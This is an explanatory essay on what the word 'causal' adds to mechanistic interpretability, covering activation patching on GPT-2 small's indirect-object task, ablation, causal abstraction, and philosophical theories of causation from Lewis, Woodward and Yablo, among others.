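# What the word "causal" adds to explanations of how neural networks work

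## How do researchers test what happens inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines, and often alters, the computations inside a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the typical question of whether a chatbot's refusal of a request depends on an internal representation of toxicity or on a superficial feature that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two mechanisms could produce the same refusals on a test set but quite different ones after release.

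Researchers usually test what happens inside a neural network by changing the network and seeing how its behavior changes, and they call the results causal for that reason. Mueller and colleagues observe that a "causal method" in this field generally means one that intervenes on some part of the model or on its inputs. So "causal" first of all describes the procedure. It is harder to say whether it also describes the resulting explanation, and the difficulty becomes clear only once we understand what these experiments do.

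### A network as a chain of computations

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them, passes the results through simple fixed functions, and outputs numbers. The intermediate values are called activations. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can stop the calculation at any step, read an activation, replace it with a different value, and run the rest of the calculation.

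Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the update as z_new = z_old + a + m. The term a comes from the layer's attention heads, each of which copies information to the current position from selected positions in the text so far. The term m comes from a small network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

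A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a vector of activations, for example "the third number up, the seventh down by half as much". A single number measures how far a vector points along a direction. Many researchers think that networks encode concepts more often along directions spread over many activations than in single activations.

### Seeing a value and setting it

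A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame level equals the gas level. The flame level determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the knob at 3, the meat comes out well done.

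An intervention on the flame replaces the flame's own rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged. If someone sets the flame to 1 (the entry suggests kerosene and a match), the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X = x). The notation distinguishes p(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X happens to have the value x, from p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x.

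Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, show how an activation can predict a behaviour without causing it. An activation h may predict refusal very well merely because an earlier layer encodes another concept that drives both h and the refusal. A researcher who only read activations would then have an excellent predictor of refusal but no way to produce it. As an invented example, suppose that half of all prompts are harmful, that an early layer detects this, and that the model refuses exactly the harmful ones. A later activation h, which the output does not use, is 1 on 90% of the harmful prompts and on 10% of the harmless ones. Among the prompts where h = 1, 90% are harmful, so p(refuse | h = 1) = 0.9. If a researcher overwrites h with 1 on every prompt, the model still refuses only half of them, because the output does not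 depend on h, so p(refuse | do(h = 1)) = 0.5. The network in this example is deterministic, and the probabilities come from the distribution of prompts.

This is confounding, a familiar problem in medicine. It can make a harmful treatment look helpful, which is worse than suggesting an effect where there is none. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary drug whose takers survive in 74% of cases, compared with 32% of everyone else. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks good because most of the people who take it have a natural resistance to the disease.

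This framework applies literally to a neural network. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the outside conditions, like the knob on the grill. They treat each activation as a variable, and the part of the calculation that produces it as that variable's rule. Overwriting an activation and letting the network run on is then an intervention in exactly Pearl's sense. They caution that this doesn't mean the network has learned a causal model of the world or reasons about causes.

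### One experiment with numbers

Much of the field's practice developed around a simple grammar task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested the language model GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to a circuit (a subset of the network's parts) of 26 attention heads.

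Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because an experimenter can vary the names, places and sentence patterns one at a time.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d means "Mary" is e^d times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this task. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

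An activation-patching experiment takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the sentence above. The logit difference is 3, so "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference, still Mary minus John, falls to -1.
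3. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted sentence again, but when the calculation reaches one chosen attention head, the experimenter overwrites that head's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after the head runs as usual. The logit difference comes out at 1.

The patch has moved the output part of the way back. To say how far, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the improvement by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

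(patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted) = (1 - (-1)) / (3 - (-1)) = 2/4 = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. In the notation of the previous section, the experiment measures the logit difference on the corrupted prompt under do(H = h_clean), where H is the head's output. In practice, researchers use many prompts. Zhang and Nanda tested each head separately, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted it as detected when that effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

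The choice of measure affects what such a search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring the logit difference avoids this problem. It also ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that only make the next word more likely to be a name. But the corrupted model gives "John" the higher logit, so a patch that simply damages the network may lower that logit and be mistaken for a partial recovery of "Mary". Checking each name's logit separately guards against this.

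The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much, because patching can only detect parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Here both sentences are in English, mention the same two people in the same order and call for a name at the end. A head that tracks any of those things has the same output in both runs, so copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Swapping in three unrelated names would reveal other heads. A head's score of 0.5 therefore depends on the measure used and on how the two prompts differ.

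### Restoring, breaking and removing

The experiment above copied a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it would restore the behaviour. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour in that setting. They also do the reverse, which they call noising. They copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score other models' answers, offers both modes and describes them in the same way.

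Breaking a component tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and the two tests can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Breaking either the head or the neuron ruins the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". An experimenter who ran only the restoring test would miss the head. Restoring the neuron is sufficient only because its clean value already contains the result of everything upstream, including the head's work.

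Ablation is an older, less precise method that needs no second prompt. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, most simply by replacing its output with zeros, and sees what the model can no longer do. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name the head is passing on, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Ablation still affects every use the model makes of whatever is removed, while a well-chosen pair of prompts can isolate one use.

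### The puzzle

Each of these experiments yields an interventional prediction, meaning a prediction of what the network will output if a given activation is set to a given value. Such predictions are hard to get in medicine or economics. Researchers don't have the rules that link a drug to recovery, so they have to infer them from trials and records, and a large body of theory covers when this is possible. But as Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote, someone who already has the mechanisms can simulate them to work out any causal fact.

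A neural network's computation graph is the full record of which values feed into which. According to Mueller and colleagues, this graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. Researchers can find out what the model would do on any prompt, with any activation set to any value, by setting the activation and running the model.

Researchers can even test what would have happened if part of a network had behaved differently. Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug, which no experiment on those patients could settle. But if a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful request, a researcher can run the model again on the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether it still answers. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.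 That may well be true of claims about concepts, but a researcher who has the network's weights can settle a claim about a specific activation by rerunning the model.

The network already lets us predict the effect of any low-level intervention, but these predictions don't explain how it works. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about these models, but argue that facts involving millions of multiplications give nobody any understanding. They say people want a simple algorithm in human terms that is faithful to the details, and they test for one by making matching swaps, called interchange interventions, in the algorithm and in the network.

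This is a reasonable account of why people want explanations, but it does not yet show what the word "causal" adds. A short summary of patching results would also be easier to understand than the raw calculation, without predicting anything the experimenter had not already seen. A better candidate for what the word adds is the ability to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Researchers could ablate any of more than 10^43 subsets of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but they would have to run the network separately to test each one. A statement that correctly predicted the results would be useful, although it would still be a prediction about interventions, just one that takes less computation than running them. Theories of causation differ on whether a causal explanation should offer anything more.

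The score of 0.5 in the worked example describes one head on one pair of sentences. A researcher who then writes that the head "signals which name came twice" is claiming more than that, and the disagreement begins over what the extra claim is. It may only be about the scores the head would get on other sentences, or it may be about something that no list of scores would include.

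## What could "causal" mean beyond a correct prediction about an intervention?

What the word "causal" adds to a patching score depends on which predictions it is meant to go beyond.

A causal claim might cover interventions beyond those already tried. In that sense, "causal" plainly adds something to a record of past scores. For example, saying that a head signals which name came twice implies a prediction about what patching the head will do with other names and sentence patterns.

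Calling an explanation causal might instead mean more than that it correctly predicts the result of every intervention in a stated class, such as all swaps of the head's output between sentences of one pattern. What more it could mean depends on how narrow the class is. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, its output copies x1, and the two inputs are equal in all the data. The explanation that the output copies x2 is right about every case in the class, but wrong about the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, concerns a case of this kind. One response there is to keep the explanation and add the condition x1 = x2. Another is to treat the failures on (0, 1) and (1, 0) as evidence that the explanation had the mechanism wrong, even where the inputs are equal. The second response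 seems right in the copying example, because the condition makes the predictions true but leaves in place a false statement about which input the output comes from.

The most demanding possibility is that "causal" means something beyond correct predictions about every possible intervention, on any part of the network, at any level of detail, with any input. If two explanations give the same predictions for all of these interventions, it is not obvious that their claims about the network still differ.

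### A table with every answer

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit small enough to make this question concrete. The circuit solves a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond and a square shown with a smile and a frown, because the objects within each pair differ.

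The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and applies the same equality rule three times. The variable B1 is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, B2 is 1 when the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal.

Suppose we had only a table of the circuit's outputs instead of the circuit itself. The four inputs have 16 possible settings. B1 and B2 can each run as usual, be held at 0 or be held at 1, which makes 9 combinations, so the table has 16 × 9 = 144 rows. When the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1 and nothing is held, the first pair matches but the second doesn't, so the output is 0. With the same inputs but B2 held at 1, the output is 1. The table gives the correct output for every intervention it covers, but few people would call it an explanation of the circuit.

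The table's most obvious shortcoming is its length, because one rule used three times generates all 144 rows. A similar table of ablations for GPT-2 small's heads would be too long for anyone to compile. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with this kind of compression, in that someone who understands a set of observations can reproduce them from something shorter. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

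The table also has no rows for a change of rule. Suppose an engineer replaces B2's rule with "1 only when both inputs are 1". The output for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 then drops from 1 to 0. Anyone who knows the three rules can work this out directly. Someone with only the table would first have to recover the rules from the rows, then assume that changing B2's rule doesn't change the other two rules. The rows support that assumption for fixing B2's value but provide no evidence about changing its rule.

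The table also doesn't cover new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she is using the three-comparison algorithm, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, but a table compiled from shapes and faces can't be used to predict this because it has no row for arrows.

Adding more rows would fix the last two omissions, which suggests a deflationary view. On this view, a causal explanation is a compact way of storing predictions about interventions, and the word "causal" adds nothing else.

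Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, seem to disagree. They argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one huge composite function, would be useless for explaining what the model does in specific contexts. Explanations by mechanism, they say, reveal opportunities for manipulation and control that mere descriptions don't. But in principle the composite function reveals them too, since the effect of any change can be computed from it, though not in a form that people can use. A deflationist can accept that, because they already require explanations to be compact.

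A better objection would give two explanations that make the same predictions about interventions and show that one is still the better causal explanation. Four philosophical theories each suggest where to look for such a pair.

### Single cases

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis holds that an actual event e depends causally on an actual event c if e would not have occurred without c. Event c causes e when a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, so c can be a cause of e even if a backup would have produced e without it.

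Lewis decides what would have happened without c by considering the possible world most like the actual one except that c is missing. In his example, a barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but not the reverse. If the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been faulty, because a faulty instrument is a smaller departure from reality than different weather. He thinks the most similar world generally has the same past as ours until just before the event in question, when the laws of nature are slightly violated.

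Overwriting an activation does almost exactly this to a network. Lewis's theory therefore correctly implies that an activation that tracks refusals without affecting them doesn't cause them, because the model would still have refused if the activation had been different.

Lewis says explicitly that his analysis covers particular cases, not generalisations, so it could add claims about individual prompts to a set of patching results. Suppose, as an invented example, that removing an activation g ends 50 of 100 refusals, and that half the prompts mention weapons and half are phrased as questions. The activation might matter when a prompt mentions weapons, or it might matter when a prompt is phrased as a question. Both explanations fit the average, but they disagree about a refused prompt that mentions weapons and isn't a question. On the first explanation, the model refused because of g, and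 on the second, it would have refused anyway. Running that prompt again with g removed shows which is right. Lewis's analysis therefore adds something when only the average is known, but what it adds is one more prediction about an intervention.

### Stable relations

James Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that explaining something means tracing how it depends on other things. This is done using what he calls active counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if an intervention changed something.

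In James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, an intervention must alone determine the value of the supposed cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. A doctor who gives a patient a drug and also orders bed rest has not intervened on the drug alone. These conditions refer to causes, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms.

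As Millière and Buckner summarise the theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable is held fixed. By that standard, the 144-row table already shows that B2 directly causes C, because it includes rows where changing only the value at which B2 is held changes the output.

Woodward also requires invariance, meaning that the relation must hold under at least some changes. In the gas grill, the flame level follows the gas level wherever the knob is set, but not if nobody presses the igniter. Invariance comes in degrees, and *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, a review of the 2003 book, agrees with him that the explanatory value of a set of equations depends on how invariant they are.

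Two explanations of the same attention head could differ in just this respect. In the sentence about John and Mary, the repeated name is also the subject of the second clause. If every test sentence has that form, "the head signals the repeated name" and "the head signals the subject of the second clause" fit all the patching results equally well. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Peter gave John's drink to" distinguishes them, because John is repeated but Peter is the subject of the second clause. A researcher can copy the head's output from this sentence into another run and see which name it affects.

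So a claim of invariance is also a set of predictions about interventions under changed circumstances. Woodward is unlikely to object, since his theory bases explanation on such predictions. Unlike a list of scores, a claim of invariance states how far the pattern extends, and a causal claim that leaves this out is difficult to test.

### Parts and what they do

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, reject the deflationary view outright. They write about neurobiology and molecular biology, where scientists explain things by describing mechanisms. They define a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The entities are parts, such as a receptor or a strand of DNA, and the activities are what the parts do, such as binding or unwinding. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand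 for an activity, and if nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. On their account, an explanation has to describe the activities that sustain a regularity, and redescribing the regularity as a series of several others is not enough.

The puzzle circuit shows how two explanations can differ in organisation. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare it with another circuit that gives the same output on all 16 inputs. In the second circuit, a variable D1 compares the first pair, as B1 does, but a variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Experiments that change only the inputs can't tell the two circuits apart, but an intervention on the first-pair variable again reveals the difference in organisation. Forcing that variable to the wrong value always flips the output of the original circuit, but doesn't change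 the output of the second, which never uses D1.

Activities are a harder test, because two mechanisms could have the same parts in the same order but differ in how each step happens. Machamer and colleagues give an example from research on protein synthesis. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow, proposed that the bases along a strand of RNA form holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid fits into a matching hole. Biologists later found that smaller RNA molecules carry the amino acids, and that their bases bond with matching bases on messenger RNA. In both accounts the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids, so changing the bases can change the protein. The accounts differ in the activity, which is fitting into a hole in Watson's proposal and forming hydrogen bonds in the later one.

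Biologists could check the consequences of this difference too. DNA sequences varied widely between species, but the RNA of ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, varied little, so it was unlikely to contain enough differently shaped holes to make each species' proteins. The activity therefore affected what people should expect to find. But this evidence came from comparing species, not from an intervention, so a deflationist would have to widen "predictions about interventions" slightly to cover it.

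Machamer and colleagues also point out that the account with the holes was intelligible, because it described a way proteins could be made, even though it was false. An account of a network's parts can likewise be satisfying without being correct.

The deflationary view is stronger for neural networks than for cells. Biologists didn't know in advance what activities they would find, and discovering that hydrogen bonding was a kind of activity helped Francis Crick work out that transfer RNA must exist. In a network, the basic activities are known from the start: multiplying, adding and applying fixed functions. A description at that level has no missing steps, but it is still the composite function that Millière and Buckner call useless. The requirement only becomes demanding when someone uses a more abstract verb, as in "this head copies the name". To show that the head copies names, rather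 than just producing a few it has memorised, a researcher would test a prediction about new inputs, namely that it also copies names it hasn't seen.

### The right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo used an example in 1992 to show how specific a cause should be. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

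Yablo makes this precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first but without the second. He treats the less specific property as part of the more specific one, so being red is part of being scarlet. None of a cause's parts may screen it off, and the cause must screen off anything it is part of. Being scarlet fails the first condition because the pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet. Being coloured fails the second because she would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red. Yablo calls a cause that meets both conditions proportional to its effect.

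The same choice comes up in patching. Suppose a researcher overwrites an attention head's output with a saved vector and the logit of "Mary" rises. The cause could be that exact vector, or it could be how far the vector points along a certain direction, regardless of its other components. Both explanations fit the one patch tried so far. The researcher can test between them by inserting other vectors that point equally far along that direction.

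So far this is one more reduction to interventions, but proportionality allows a better challenge to the deflationist. The statement "she pecks at red" makes the same prediction for every colour she could be shown as a lookup table that lists every shade and whether she pecks at it. If the short statement is still the better causal explanation, then "causal" means more than correctly predicting the result of every possible intervention.

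Philosophers dispute whether proportionality is a fact about causation. Woodward reviews the objections in his post *Proportionality* (2021). Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a variable Y that takes the value 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more specific than the effect required, yet it would be odd to call it false. Thomas Bontly thinks proportionality comes from how people use language, not from causation itself.

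Woodward's own proposal lies in between. He distinguishes causal claims that are false, because they report a dependence that doesn't exist, from those that leave out a real one. Citing "coloured" as the cause of the pigeon's pecking is the first kind of mistake. Citing "scarlet" is the second kind when it fails to convey that the pigeon also pecks at other reds. Omission is a matter of degree, so a claim can be true and still less proportional than another.

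This repair is sensible, but it doesn't help against the complete list, which includes every true dependence and no false ones. The only advantages left to "red" are that it is short and that people can apply it. Those are good reasons to prefer it, and a deflationist already accepts them. So under the most demanding meaning of "beyond predictions", none of the four theories clearly identifies anything more that is true of a neural network. They do show how much a causal claim can add to the experiments people have actually run. They also show that choosing the variables is a large part of the work, since someone could have a complete table of results and still not think of the word "red".

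Geiger, Harding and Icard, who work in the field, reach a similar position. An experimenter can reproduce the effect of every setting of B1 and B2 in the original circuit by performing sufficiently elaborate operations on the circuit that computes its answer directly. They accept that this second circuit therefore implements the original's algorithm in a minimal sense. They grant that many people will feel it doesn't, and trace that feeling to ideas about what makes an explanation good. They find it hard to imagine demanding more than such an interventionist account when explaining one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. But researchers are almost never in that situation. They see a small sample of behaviour, they want to know what further training would do, and the tasks they care about have no sharp boundaries, so a good explanation has to help with cases that nobody has observed.

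### How interpretability researchers use the word

Researchers often imply "causal" by saying "mechanistic". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of that word. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain all or part of how it gets from input to output. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from a particular community that grew up around AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability.

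Only the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" requires a causal claim. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that current work labelled mechanistic seldom refers to causality, so the label alone is not evidence that anyone has made or tested such a claim.

Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. This is a causal mechanism in the narrow sense, but the stricter definition would also require an explanation of how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work in the field and that few people have adopted it.

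A more common usage ties "causal" to tests of necessity and sufficiency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes causal reasoning as determining whether a component is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It recommends ablation to test necessity and restoring a clean activation to test sufficiency. It counts a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

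The patching test doesn't quite match that definition, because the rest of the network is also active in a patched run. The review's definitions also don't specify the inputs on which the behaviour has to disappear or occur. Someone who uses "causal" this way may mean only that two experiments came out as hoped, or may mean that they would come out the same way on a wide range of prompts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks words from the model's probabilities. An ontic explanation refers to real entities in the model, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, which excludes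 correlations, general laws and statements of purpose such as "the heart is for pumping blood". A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions.

Falsifiability directly requires predictions. The ontic requirement also involves interventions, although it looks like the best candidate for adding something beyond correct predictions, because the entities that Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind are features, which researchers have to posit much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Two of their three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property are interventional. Removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and patching the information in from elsewhere must make the model more likely to mistake its input for something that has the property. The third condition is that the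 activations correlate with the property.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. If the original puzzle circuit were offered as an explanation of the one that computes its answer directly, it would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

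Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness, however, requires only that the activations given by the explanation closely match the model's on some set of data. An explanation could match an activation perfectly and still wrongly give it a role in the output, as with the activation that tracks refusals without affecting them. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the causal structure must also match at each stage. Checking that requires intervening on the intermediate steps as well as comparing their values.

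## Who decides which operations count as interventions on a concept?

Intervening on an intermediate step is simple when the step is a single activation that an experimenter can overwrite. But many explanations involve concepts, such as honesty or toxicity, that nobody can overwrite directly. Someone has to choose an operation on the network and declare that it changes the model's honesty, for example. If the explanation's prediction then fails, either the explanation or the declaration could be wrong.

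In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that causal models in general have this problem. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions, which are mathematical operations on the model, but people perform actions, such as prescribing a pill or retraining a network. Until someone specifies which action corresponds to which intervention, the model makes no testable predictions about actions.

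### A prediction that cannot fail

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which follow a joint normal distribution. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure no hidden factor drives both, and wants to know whether A causes B or B causes A.

Sofia says that A causes B and proposes a test. If Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause.

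After Omar's first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, and B has mean 0 and variance 7. Sofia points out that B isn't 5, so he hasn't done what she asked. After his second attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. After his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1. Sofia says this is what she predicted, so A causes B.

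Each of her objections sounds reasonable, and she may be right about A and B. But she predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A's distribution, and she only accepts that Omar has "set B to 5" if A's distribution doesn't change. Her prediction will therefore come true whether A causes B or B causes A.

Someone who thinks that B causes A could argue the same way. In Omar's original data, A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 among the cases where B is 5. If B causes A, setting B to 5 should give A that distribution. This person would respond to Omar's third result by saying that Omar must have interfered with A, since A no longer responds to B. Both sides could keep rejecting experiments this way, and no result would decide between them.

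### Matching actions to interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues formalize the problem by starting with a set of actions, one of which is leaving the system alone. Each action produces a distribution of raw measurements, such as the pixels of an image. A representation is a set of higher-level variables computed from those measurements. A causal model of the representation has to match the variables' distribution when the system is left alone, and it predicts a distribution for each intervention.

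An interpretation specifies, for each action, which of the model's interventions, if any, the action counts as performing. The model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if, whenever an action a counts as an intervention d, the actual distribution of the variables under a is the one the model predicts for d. The same model can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another.

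The obvious interpretation uses the causal model's definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on a variable if it gives that variable the specified distribution, leaves the rules for all the other variables unchanged, and creates no new dependencies between variables.

But the rules together determine the whole distribution, so an action that satisfies them must produce exactly what the model predicts. If an action produces anything else, it doesn't count as the intervention. Every model that fits the observational data is therefore interventionally valid, whichever way its arrows point, and no experiment can refute its predictions about interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular.

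### Raising total cholesterol

A simplified medical example shows how much the interpretation matters. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Suppose their levels are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A heart-disease score equals 2 × LDL - HDL plus random noise, so LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Researchers measure only the score and total cholesterol (LDL + HDL).

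Total cholesterol has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with the score is 2 - 1 = 1. In the data, then, the average score is higher by 1/2 for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A causal model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease can match these data exactly. It predicts that raising total cholesterol by 1 will raise the expected score by 0.5. But there are many ways to raise total cholesterol by 1:

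| Action | Change in total cholesterol | Change in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 1 | -1 |
| Raise both by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If raising LDL by 1 counts as raising total cholesterol by 1, the model is wrong, because the score rises by 2. Researchers could discover this without knowing that LDL and HDL exist, since the score would not match the model's prediction for the new level of total cholesterol.

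Under the circular interpretation, the same result does not count against the model. Raising LDL alone changes how the score depends on total cholesterol, so a defender can say that the action was an intervention on both variables. Raising LDL and HDL equally counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, and the prediction is correct for that action.

A model with the arrow reversed, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, can also fit the data. It predicts that raising the score by 1 will raise total cholesterol by 1/6, but raising the score by 1 through a 0.5 increase in LDL raises total cholesterol by 0.5. If any action that shifts a variable in the specified way counts as an intervention on it, neither direction gives a valid causal model. Total cholesterol is the wrong variable for this purpose because it adds two things with opposite effects.

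### Four reasonable requirements

It would be natural to look for an interpretation that isn't circular but still respects common sense. Jørgensen and colleagues list requirements that a sensible interpretation might be expected to meet, including these four:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
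- **D2.** An action can't count as two interventions that have different predicted results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a certain intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- **D4.** If an action creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out, it doesn't count as an intervention at all.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the variables' distribution. Suppose that an action counts as raising total cholesterol by 1. By D4, its results are compatible with the model's graph, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one that replaces every rule at once, would produce exactly those results. If we add this intervention to the ones under consideration, the action counts as the new intervention by D1 and still counts as raising total cholesterol by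 1 by D3. By D2, the two interventions must then have the same predicted result, so the model's prediction for raising total cholesterol by 1 was correct.

The same argument works for any action and any intervention. Together, the requirements let a defender redescribe any awkward result as the expected outcome of some more complicated intervention, even though each requirement looks harmless by itself.

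### What to give up

A model can fail a test only if its interpretation violates at least one of the four requirements. One option is to allow only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. This gives up D1, because an action can then look exactly like a partial intervention without counting as one. In the cholesterol example, the defender's excuse was that raising LDL also changed how heart disease depends on cholesterol. That change would be a partial intervention on heart disease, so the defender can no longer use the excuse, and the model is refuted.

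We could instead give up D2 and treat every action as an intervention on single variables. An action then counts as setting B to 5 if B ends up at 5 and its usual rule wouldn't have put it there, no matter what else changed. Omar's second attempt counts, and because A came out as 1, it refutes Sofia's model. This seems too strict, since Omar may really have changed A as well.

Admitting only perfect interventions can be too strict in a similar way. The more actions people can perform, the more likely one of them is to affect the system in a way the interpretation doesn't allow for, and then even a sensible model fails.

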